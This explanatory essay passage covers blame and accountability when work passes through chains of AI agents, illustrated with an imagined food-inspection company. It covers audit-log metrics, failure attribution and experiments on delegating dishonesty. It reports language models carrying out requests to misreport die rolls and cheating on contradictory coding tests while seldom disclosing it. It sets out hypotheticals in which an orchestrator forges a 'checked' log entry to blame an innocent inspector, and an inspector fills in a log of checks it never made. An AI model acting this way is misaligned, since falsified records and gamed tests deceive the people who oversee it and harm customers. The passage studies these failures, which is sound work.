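The same thing happens among firms that fix prices. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that agree to restrict output but can observe only the market price, not each other's production. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger, all of them produce more for a fixed period, which lowers everyone's profits. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows that a low price means weak demand. They still raise output, because without the threat of lower profits each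 firm would gain by overproducing.

One defence of withholding the bonus is that the inspector accepted the gamble in advance and earns 60 more than its costs on average. On this view, missing a bonus is a term of the job, not a punishment. That is reasonable for a pay scheme, but it doesn't justify dismissal, a bad reference or a public finding of fault, which all imply that the inspector did something wrong. The company should therefore keep a withheld bonus out of the inspector's disciplinary record.

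In practice a company can't be certain that its bonus works. If it is 95 per cent sure that the inspector checked, a spoiled load should raise its suspicion from 5 to 17 per cent, as in the earlier calculation. That may justify looking at the records, but not blaming the inspector.

### What a log has to contain

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe what a record must contain for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict on an AI agent. The auditor has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. They propose two measures for each question.

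Suppose five actions matter for a shipment: the head office orders a check, the orchestrator relays the order, the door is opened, the temperature is read and the cooling unit is tested. The log doesn't record the door opening. Its entries for the order and the relay are complete, but those for the reading and the test lack the result and the instrument, which are half the necessary details. They name the inspector but don't link its work to the orchestrator's instruction. The log also omits one of the job's five phases, a 12-minute second attempt after the first reading failed. The company has three rules: an order must precede the check, the check must follow within an hour, and the temperature must be below 5°C.

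| Question | Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions in the log | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| | Record fidelity: average share of necessary details kept for each logged action | (1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.75 |
| In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of phases that the log identifies | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| | Gap burden: total length of the missing phases | 12 minutes |
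| Did it break a rule? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the log can settle | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| | Audit detection latency: delay before the log could reveal a breach | 8 hours, if the inspector uploads the log 8 hours after a breach |
| Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of relevant actions traceable all the way to the original principal | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| | Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered, starting from whoever acted | (1 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1 |
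| Is the evidence intact? | Integrity strength: a level from 0 to 3 | 2, if each entry is mathematically linked to the one before |
| | Verification cost: time needed to confirm that the record is intact | 2 seconds, say |

The log in this example covers most of the actions but is poor evidence of who was responsible. It also cannot show whether an agent broke the temperature rule, however many entries it contains, because none of them includes a result. Nian and colleagues prove that, in general, if every relevant entry lacks a detail that a rule depends on, the log cannot show whether an agent broke that rule.

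The integrity levels for logs run from 0 to 3. Level 0 logs have no protection. At level 1, nobody can delete entries. At level 2, entries are linked so that altering one breaks the links after it. At level 3, logs are digitally signed and an outsider can verify them. Signing a log doesn't reveal tampering that happened before it was signed.

Good records need not slow an AI agent down much. Aegis, a program described by Nian and colleagues, intercepts each action before it takes effect, checks it against the rules and signs a record of it. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. But Aegis recorded only the agent that carried out the action and the session it belonged to. It did not record everyone who had passed down the instruction, which is often what an investigator most needs to know in a chain of delegation.

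Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on tools they built themselves and did not fully audit any working system. They also do not say how high a score should be. An attribution completeness of 0.4 is clearly too low for the food company, but it is hard to say whether 0.9 would be enough.

### How well investigators read a full log

Even with a complete log, an investigator can blame the wrong agent. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures of AI systems on tasks such as repairing software, and had language models identify the component at fault and the decisive step. With the full record, the models identified the right component 65.9 per cent of the time and the right step 30.3 per cent of the time. When they were given only each component's output, without the instructions it had received, the figures fell to about 54 and 17 per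 cent. Letting the models rerun the system from a suspect step raised step accuracy to 33.3 per cent but barely improved component accuracy.

Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to rank log entries by how likely they were to contain the decisive error. It found the exact step in about 91 per cent of cases where researchers had inserted the error, but in only 27 per cent of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected. A company that tests its investigators on planted errors may therefore greatly overestimate how well they find natural ones.

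Some of the difficulty lies in choosing a standard for blame, even when the facts are known. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the point at which failure became inevitable. If an agent makes a mistake that a later agent was supposed to catch, they attribute the failure to the later agent. Suppose an inspector skipped a check, and the orchestrator was required to compare the inspector's log with a door sensor but didn't. This rule would attribute the failure to the orchestrator, though another investigator could reasonably blame the inspector.

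*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts given complete logs disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, an analyst expected the system to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. The paper concludes that several attributions can be valid at once. More logging would not settle such a disagreement, but the company could prevent some disagreements by stating beforehand what each agent must do and whose errors it must catch.

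### A false report that implicates someone else

Neither set of natural failures was designed to give agents a reason to falsify the log, but agents in a chain of delegation may have one. Suppose the orchestrator doesn't relay the order for a container, and the food spoils. The inspector's reports reach the head office through the orchestrator, so the orchestrator can add a false "checked" entry in the inspector's name. If the head office believes the entry, it will conclude that nobody failed.

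Suppose the head office then finds the container's seal unbroken, which proves that nobody opened it. The inspector had never heard of the container, but if the head office assumes that the orchestrator passes on orders and reports faithfully, it has to conclude that the inspector skipped the check and lied.

The false entry helps the orchestrator even if the head office is suspicious. Suppose inspectors that skip a check always write "checked". Without the forged entry, the missing report would have shown that the order never arrived, and so that the orchestrator was at fault. With the entry, a head office that knows either agent might have written it can only go back to the earlier probabilities. It therefore assigns a probability of 0.040/(0.040 + 0.072) = 0.36 to the orchestrator being responsible for the missing check and 0.64 to the inspector, even though the inspector is innocent.

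A digital signature would prevent this forgery if only the inspector held the key. But a signature shows only who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, so the inspector could still sign a false "checked" entry. The messaging system, not just the inspector, should record whether the order arrived, because the inspector could deny receiving it.

Records can be very misleading when whoever keeps them has a stake in what they show. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. An inspector that invents temperatures would have the same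 reason to choose plausible ones.

The researchers then tested a different arrangement in a randomised trial. 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, reports that 233 of 473 plants had an auditor assigned at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, independent agencies rechecked some of their readings at random, and in the second year the auditors received a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and Duflo and colleagues found that the plants also cut their emissions. The trial changed several things at once, so these results don't show how much the rechecks alone achieved. But they suggest that a company should not let the orchestrator choose or pay whoever audits the inspector, particularly as supervisors can gain by suppressing bad reports.

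Better pay cannot fully replace such checks. *Optimal Contract under Moral Hazard with Soft Information* (Roger, 2013) models an agent that alone sees the result of its work. Even the best contract does not make the agent report truthfully in every case. Audits and payments are complements in this model, so the company can't substitute one for the other.

### Approvals without verification

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that human approval of AI agents' work loses its meaning once the agents produce it faster than people can verify it. They say a decision falls into a responsibility vacuum if someone carries it out, but nobody has both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it.

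A reviewer may have to approve more decisions each day than they can properly verify. If a proper review of an inspection takes 10 minutes, a reviewer can complete 48 in an eight-hour day. With 40 loads a day, the reviewer has time to check each one. With 400, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each and will tend to approve any load logged as "checked". Those approvals all carry the reviewer's name, but they add almost no evidence beyond the inspector's claim.

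Romanchuk and Bondar add that more automated checks can make this worse, because a reviewer short of time will look at the row of passed checks instead of the underlying evidence. Careful and reflexive approvals produce the same entry, so the records don't reveal the change. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, makes the same point about people who review automated decisions. The paper distinguishes evidence that someone followed a procedure from evidence that lets an investigator work out afterwards whether the decision was sound. An approval log may provide only the first kind.

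The case study in *The Responsibility Vacuum* consists of short, invented pieces of code, so it does not test the paper's argument. One piece accepts the words "tests: pass" as proof that the tests passed. Romanchuk and Bondar describe the examples as schematic and say that their conclusion follows from their assumptions without empirical validation. The code illustrates how a system could accept a claim without checking it, but it provides no evidence of how often reviewers approve work they haven't understood, or of the threshold at which Romanchuk and Bondar believe review suddenly breaks down.

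The simpler part of the argument is still convincing, because nobody can properly review 400 loads in the time needed for 48. Romanchuk and Bondar see three options. The company can slow the work down, make someone responsible for whole batches instead of single decisions, or let the system decide and accept the consequences as an organisation. A reviewer responsible for the batch could choose 48 loads at random, check them properly and leave the rest unsigned. The company would then have an honest estimate of how many loads had been checked, though it would not know what happened to the other 352.

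### The value and cost of independent evidence

Independent records can settle cases that outcomes cannot. The door sensor in the basic model records an opening 80 per cent of the time when the inspector checks and 20 per cent when it doesn't. If a load spoils and the sensor recorded no opening, the three figures from the three-tier calculation become 0.040 × 0.8 = 0.032, 0.072 × 0.8 = 0.058 and 0.072 × 0.2 = 0.014. The probability that the inspector failed is 0.55, which just passes the "more likely than not" test. If the messaging system also confirms that the order arrived, the orchestrator is cleared and the probability that the inspector failed rises to 0.80.

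| Evidence about a spoiled load | Orchestrator failed | Inspector failed | Nobody failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoilage alone | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| "Checked" entry, taken at face value | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Checked" entry, if only the inspector might lie | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Checked" entry, if either agent might have invented it | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Sensor recorded no opening | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
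| Sensor recorded no opening, and the order arrived | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Seal unbroken, origin of the "checked" entry unknown | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |

Random audits cost more than a sensor, but they can also replace the bonus that penalises faultless inspectors. Suppose the company pays a wage *w* whether or not the food spoils, audits a share *q* of loads, and pays nothing if an audit reveals a skipped check. The inspector will check if *qw* is at least 30, so the lowest sufficient wage is 30/*q*. If each audit costs *v*, the company spends

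30/*q* + *qv*

per shipment. This is lowest when *q* = √(30/*v*), provided that an audit costs at least 30. For an audit that costs 50, the company should audit about 77 per cent of loads and pay a wage of 39, for a total of about 77. The bonus costs it 90 on average, so the audits are cheaper, and no inspector loses pay through bad luck.

Random audits cost more than the bonus when each audit costs more than 67.5. At 120 per audit, the best random scheme costs 120 per shipment, whereas investigating only spoiled loads costs 87, including the wage of 75 from the basic model. But these investigations work only if evidence of the skipped check survives the journey, and they cannot detect skipped checks on loads that arrived sound.

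The company can also learn how reliable an inspector is much faster through audits. If the inspector skips a fifth of its checks, the company can estimate that rate from 100 random audits with a standard error of 4 percentage points. To get the same precision from spoilage alone, it would need about 930 deliveries and would have to know the spoilage rates of 0.1 and 0.4 exactly.

These calculations assume that audits make no mistakes. Suppose an audit always detects a skipped check but also wrongly reports one in 5 per cent of the loads that the inspector did check. If inspectors skip 5 per cent of their checks, an audit of 1,000 loads will report about 50 skipped checks correctly and about 48 wrongly, so nearly half of its findings will be false. That share grows as inspectors become more reliable, and if the threat of an audit makes them check every load, all the findings will be false.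 The company should therefore look for a second independent record, such as the door sensor's, before it treats a check as skipped.

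## Delegating to avoid blame

Audits and sensors help a company only if it wants to know what its inspector did. In the examples so far, the subordinates have acted strategically, while the head office has tried to get its food checked at a reasonable cost. But superiors can act strategically too. If people blame whoever made the last decision, a manager who expects trouble has a reason to delegate that decision.

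Some firms offer to take the blame on a client's behalf. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes a firm of crisis managers whose advertising promises that an interim executive can push through unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership takes over "untainted". The paper tests in the laboratory whether delegating a decision shifts the blame for it.

### Letting a deputy choose

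In an experiment in Zurich, groups of four students divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. The fair split gave everyone 5 points, while the unfair split gave 9 each to a "dictator" and a deputy and 1 each to two recipients. The dictator could choose a split or pass the choice to the deputy, who then had to make it. The deputy had no special skill or information and gained as much from the unfair split as the dictator did, so the usual reasons for delegating were absent. Afterwards, one of the recipients could give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

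The table shows how many points recipients took, on average, after an unfair split.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from dictator | Taken from deputy |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The deputy, after the dictator delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The deputy, when the dictator could only be fair or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| A die, after the dictator delegated to it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

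Delegating to the deputy cut the dictator's punishment by more than two thirds. Delegating to a die also helped a little. In that version, recipients took 4.64 points from dictators who chose the unfair split themselves and slightly less from those who left the choice to the die.

Dictators seem to have anticipated this. When recipients could punish, 56 per cent of dictators delegated, compared with 17 per cent when recipients could not. Each version had only about 35 dictators, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance. Delegating also earned dictators the most, an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played ten rounds with changing partners, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five, and recipients did not learn to punish it more.

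Delegation did not make the results less fair, however. With the threat of punishment, 61 per cent of groups reached the fair split when delegation was possible and 63 per cent when it was not, because six in ten deputies chose fairly. Delegating gave the dictators protection when the deputy chose the unfair split.

### A measure of responsibility

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure that divides responsibility according to how much each person's move raised the probability of the bad outcome. The probabilities depend on what an observer expects people in each position to do. In the main version of their experiment, 17 per cent of dictators chose the unfair split, 56 per cent delegated, and 40 per cent of deputies then chose unfairly. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is therefore 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or about 0.39. Delegating raises it to 0.40, and the deputy's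 unfair choice raises it to 1. The dictator accounts for 0.01 of the total rise of 0.61, about 2 per cent, and the deputy for the rest. The measure assigns no responsibility to chance or to moves that lower the probability.

The measure explained 42 per cent of the variation in punishment. A measure based only on how unequal the outcome was explained 21 per cent, one based on how unkind each person's action was explained 29 per cent, and the product of the two explained 37 per cent. Intentions alone explain punishment poorly because recipients punished the same decision to delegate differently depending on what the deputy did. They took 1.31 points from a delegating dictator if the deputy was unfair, but only 0.24 if the deputy was fair.

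The measure still understates how much recipients blamed the dictator. It assigns a delegating dictator 2 per cent of the responsibility, but recipients directed about a quarter of the pair's punishment at the dictator. Many of them presumably thought that someone who could have guaranteed a fair split should have done so, which is the idea behind counterfactual responsibility.

The measure's result also depends heavily on what people expect the subordinate to do. Suppose a fifth of depot managers order their inspectors to skip the check, half leave the decision to the inspector, and the rest order a check that the inspector always makes. If inspectors left to decide skip the check 40 per cent of the time, the probability of a skipped check before the manager chooses is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Leaving the decision to the inspector keeps it at 0.4, so the manager bears no responsibility. If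 such inspectors skip the check 90 per cent of the time, the initial probability is 0.65 and leaving the decision to them raises it to 0.9. The manager then bears 0.25/0.35, or 71 per cent, of the responsibility. On this measure, a manager who knowingly relies on a bad inspector can't escape blame, provided that whoever assigns the blame also knows how bad the inspector is.

### Powerless deputies and chosen agents

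People sometimes blame an intermediary who could not have prevented an unfair outcome. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* describes an experiment by Grossman and Oexl in which recipients punished dictators less for delegating, even when the intermediary could only choose between two unfair splits. Recipients also punished the intermediary more for choosing one of these splits than when the dictator had chosen it directly. They did not punish the intermediary more when the intermediary could only start a random draw.

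This is a problem for Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, which would assign all the responsibility to the dictator because passing the choice to someone who can only be unfair makes an unfair outcome certain. The intermediary also had no counterfactual responsibility, because they could not have prevented the harm. Recipients apparently reacted to someone having made a choice and gave too little weight to what that choice could change.

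A principal can also pick an agent who will do something unpleasant without being told. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals tended to hire the agents who gave least. Such a principal never has to order anyone to be selfish, and the agent can feel that it is only doing its job.

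Later experiments gave more mixed results. *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020) let principals choose whether to delegate, and found that those who kept the decision gave less than agents did. Perhaps the greediest people felt no need to shift blame to an agent. Delegating only the announcement of a decision can backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's experiment, *Shifting blame?*, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily when a spokesperson delivered the bad news and blame could be shifted. The researchers attribute this to the way the spokespersons delivered the news.

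### Preferring not to know

Delegation protects a superior best when the superior can plausibly claim ignorance. Suppose a depot manager loses a bonus of 40 whenever a load leaves late. The inspector has skipped a check, and the manager could find this out just by looking at the door sensor. When a load spoils, the company fines the manager 200 only if the manager knew about the skipped check.

A manager who reads the sensor will hold the load back for a check and lose 40, because shipping it anyway would cost 0.4 × 200 = 80 on average. Managers lose nothing if they don't read the sensor, so they leave it unread, even though a late check would add 300 to the expected value of the delivery. The company can correct this by fining the manager more than 100 for any unchecked load that spoils, whether or not the manager had read the sensor. Not reading it would then cost the manager more than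 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average, so reading it would be cheaper.

A rule that punishes superiors only for what they know discourages supervision when they can decide how much to find out. The fine for knowingly shipping an unchecked load seemed reasonable because most people think that is worse than shipping one unknowingly.

### Asking a machine to cheat

A principal who delegates to a machine has new ways to ask for something without saying it outright. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting all sixes paid 60 cents. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the reporting to a simple program. The first study had 597 participants. A second study, with 801 participants,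 made delegation optional. About half of those given the option delegated, and the results were nearly the same as in the first study.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

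Someone who turns a dial towards profit has ordered only profit, without having to write a rule that plainly orders a lie, such as "if the roll is 1, report 6". The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a participant who chose at random would usually have counted as a cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead, and the dial results held when they changed the dial's labels.

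In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a person and once for a language model. Participants said they wanted some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, with no clear difference between those for people and those for machines. Some instructions were ambiguous. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

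The agents' behaviour differed far more than the instructions did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal had wanted. They also gave the instructions to GPT-4, and later to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. When the principal wanted every roll reported as a six, Llama complied 79 per cent of the time and the other three models 98 per cent. Many of the people reported honestly instead, although this cost them money.

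The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which participants declared their earnings and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Principals wanted mach**ine agents to declare slightly less of their income (82.9 per cent) than they wanted human agents to declare (85.0 per cent). Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating across the two tasks, while the models carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

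Warnings helped, but how much depended on their wording and position. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the three newer models in the die task. Only an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed directly after the principal's instruction, made most of their responses honest. A company that wants honest logs should put "do not record a check you have not made" next to the order, rather than rely on a general statement of values elsewhere in the system.

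Köbis and colleagues accessed these models in January 2025, and nobody seems to have published a replication with models from late 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which gave five newer models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because a test contradicted the assignment. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. When these three models cheated, they clearly explained the conflict to the user only 27 per cent of the time. The tasks were different, so these results do not establish whether the newer Claude models would refuse a direct request to lie about dice. They do show that a company can no longer assume that all AI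 agents comply at the same rate.

Delegating to machines can make people behave better as well as worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found an improvement in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The effect may depend largely on whether the principal gains at someone else's expense or together with the group.

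### How people divide blame between a user and an AI

A principal who delegates to a machine escapes blame only if other people blame the machine. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about a fictional AI system that makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen what happened. The table gives average blame ratings from two of their five studies, with 52 to 80 participants per version.

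| Version of the story | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI consists of a language model and a tool | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) |

The user's blame fell by more than a third when the user named only the goal. In that version the goal was innocent, so participants may have assumed the user didn't know what the AI would do. Someone who gives a vague order while expecting a crime is in a different moral position, but an outsider who sees only the order can't tell whether the person expected a crime.

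In the last row, describing the AI as two components instead of one reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had given the same instruction. If people judge real cases in the same way, a company that puts an orchestrator between itself and its inspector will attract less blame for what the inspector does, even if it added the orchestrator for good reasons. The two figures come from different studies with separate participants, so the comparison is worth repeating within one study.

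Adding another person had a similar effect. When the story included a developer who had ignored or omitted security tests, participants rated the developer as highly causal and the user as less so, but hardly changed their view of the AI.

Participants blamed people more than machines in the same role. When the AI told a person to make money and the person chose hacking, participants rated the person's blame at about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a machine as less free to disobey an order. If so, delegating to an obedient machine would protect a principal from blame well when the orders are vague but poorly when they are explicit.

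### Moral crumple zones

After real accidents, people often blame someone who was near the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

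One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, now in control of an aircraft whose instruments disagreed, put it into a stall. They made serious errors, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and the system returned control to them at the hardest moment. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the people who designed this division of work between pilots and automation.

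Two differences may reconcile Elish's pattern with Carro and Lagnado's results, in which participants readily blamed the AI. Those participants only had to move a slider to assign blame, while an airline, a court or an angry customer usually wants someone to dismiss, punish or sue, and a program can't serve that purpose. The fictional user in Carro and Lagnado's study had also left the AI to work alone, whereas the operators in Elish's cases were supposed to be supervising.

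A company can create a crumple zone without meaning to. A reviewer who has to approve 400 loads in a day has no time to check them, but when one spoils, the records will show that the reviewer approved it. This reviewer is closer to Grossman and Oexl's powerless intermediary than to Bartling and Fischbacher's deputy, who could choose freely between the two splits.

### Volkswagen's engineers

Blame can move down a human hierarchy in the same way. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It worked like the inspector that reads only the two sensors the company audits, except that the software was doing what the people who wrote it intended.

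The next month, Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, told a congressional committee that this had not been a corporate decision, and blamed "a couple of software engineers". In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and admitted facts that contradicted him. Supervisors in engine development had realised in 2006 that their new diesel engine could not meet the coming American emissions limits and still appeal to buyers, and had gone ahead with the software. When some engineers objected, a senior manager told them to continue and not to get caught.

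American courts sent an engineer, James Liang, to prison for 40 months and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, for seven years. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within a week of the accusation, saying he was not aware of any wrongdoing on his part. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, and he denied the accusations.

The case shows how readily a company blames a fraud on the lowest-ranking people involved. It is a weaker example of a vague order, because someone in the middle of the hierarchy gave a fairly explicit one. Above that level, the pressure was to sell diesel cars in America under emissions limits that the engineers could not meet. An executive who applied that pressure could have known about the software, guessed, or deliberately not asked, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

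### From the laboratory to organisations

The experiments show that people can blame whoever makes a decision instead of the person who delegated it, and that some people delegate for this reason. They are weaker evidence of how often managers do so. The students in Zurich earned about 23 francs and the die rollers could earn at most 60 cents, while a manager may be risking a career. Larger stakes could make people more eager to shift blame, or more careful about losing control of the decision.

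The laboratory experiment also leaves out most features of an organisation. Bartling and Fischbacher's deputy could not refuse the decision, complain about it or pass it on. Dictators and deputies did not choose each other and had no continuing relationship. In a firm, a subordinate who takes the blame may expect a promotion in return, or may keep the emails as evidence. Recipients in the experiment knew who had decided what, whereas a customer with a spoiled delivery usually knows only the company's name and will blame the company. Shifting blame probably works better inside an organisation, or before an investigator who can see the separate roles, than with customers.

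Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks left out collusion and teamwork. They found that 74 per cent of participants, after trying all the arrangements, would prefer to do such tasks themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, so people who delegate may be less honest on average than the population.

### Wrongdoing that nobody ordered

Even with these limits, the evidence suggests that principals ask for more cheating when they can leave the details to the agent, and that some agents supply those details. Köbis and colleagues mention two cases in which nobody needed to request the particular deception. A profit-maximising ride-sharing algorithm urged drivers to move so as to create artificial shortages, which raised fares, and a writing tool turned users' vague guidance into product reviews with specific false claims.

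When people delegate to other people, the subordinates' reluctance to cheat limits the harm from dishonest requests. Of the 390 principals in the die study, 55 wanted the machine to cheat fully, or about 14 in every 100. At the rates above, human agents would carry out four to six of those 14 requests and the models about 13. The machines therefore produce two to four times as much full cheating from the same share of dishonest principals. If delegation also becomes cheaper and more frequent, the total will rise further.

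Suppose the head office tells the orchestrator that every load must be checked and on the road by six, but there is time to check only half of them. The orchestrator, which has to report on the log, tells the inspector to make sure the log is complete by six. The inspector completes it, though it can't have checked every load. Each of them can point to an instruction that looks innocent, because the head office asked for checks, the orchestrator asked only for a complete log, and the inspector did as it was told.

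This failure differs from the shirking in the basic model because the inspector isn't saving itself any effort. It may have correctly understood that its superiors cared more about a clean record than about whether the fish was kept cold. Sincere compliance protects the principal, but it doesn't help the customer if the principal would rather not know about problems. An inspector that replied "I can check half of these by six; which half?" would be less obedient and much more useful. The head office would then know about the shortfall and have to extend the deadline or put in writing that half the food could leave unchecked.

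## Liability when delegates do not obey

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, and much of it concerns agents who exceed or ignore their instructions. Suppose a company clearly orders its inspector to check a load of fish, and the inspector writes "checked" without doing so. The fish is spoiled, a restaurant serves it, and a diner falls ill. The company can dismiss or sue the inspector for disobeying, but the disobedience usually makes little difference to the diner, who can often claim against the company anyway.

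The agency rules below are mainly American. Most come from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that American courts often follow.

### What an agent has authority to do

An agent has actual authority to do whatever it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a principal who asks for a document to go by overnight mail without naming a courier, which gives the agent implied authority to choose one. If the principal set a $100 limit and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to bear the extra $50. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) change the example so that the principal says only that the document is urgent, and the agent picks a $150 service although others cost $100 and $75. They think the agent probably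 had authority to do so, in which case the principal would have to reimburse it.

This test resembles sincere compliance, except that the agent's reading of the order must be reasonable as well as honest. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) states that an agent must sometimes ask for clarification, and must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts the principal would want to know. An inspector that finds a door frozen shut can therefore choose a sensible alternative, but should report it. One that skips the check and writes "checked" has disobeyed a lawful instruction and broken its duty of honesty.

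Apparent authority protects outsiders. It exists when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Suppose the orchestrator has booked trucks for the company for years, and the company privately tells it to spend no more than 500 per truck. If the orchestrator then books one at 700, a trucking firm that didn't know about the limit can hold the company to the full price. The company can then try to recover 200 from the orchestrator. Desai and Riedl point out that without such rules, principals could keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones.

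In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Liability is less clear when a consumer sends an AI agent to deal with a business. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects it to depend on what the consumer delegated, whether the consumer's setup of the agent created apparent authority, and which confirmations the software required.

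### Wrongs that the principal forbade

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An employee can disobey an order and still be within that scope. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the path of a rival omnibus and caused an accident, despite written instructions not to race or obstruct other omnibuses. The court held the company liable because he was still doing his job, though badly. Otherwise, any employer could avoid liability by forbidding carelessness. An inspector that skips a check is likewise doing its job badly, so its disobedience doesn't take it outside that scope.

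An employee leaves the scope of employment by doing something unconnected with the job. A truck driver who makes a short detour for lunch usually stays within it, while one who takes the truck to the seaside for the weekend does not. English judges have called the longer departure a "frolic" since 1834. Under the Restatement, the employer isn't liable for an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. An inspector that switches off the cooling because a competitor paid it to would probably be acting outside the scope of employment.

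Some courts look at the risks a business creates instead of the employee's purpose. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned valves on a drydock wall and flooded the dock. He wasn't trying to serve his employer, the government, but an appeal court held it liable because damage of this general kind was a foreseeable result of having a crew live aboard a ship in drydock. A court using this reasoning might also hold the food company liable for sabotage, since giving someone unsupervised access to cooling units creates the opportunity for it.

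A company usually isn't vicariously liable for what independent contractors do. Courts distinguish them from employees mainly by how much the hirer controls the way they work, not just the result. If a food company hires an inspection firm and leaves the method to it, the inspection firm is liable for what its inspector does and the food company normally is not.

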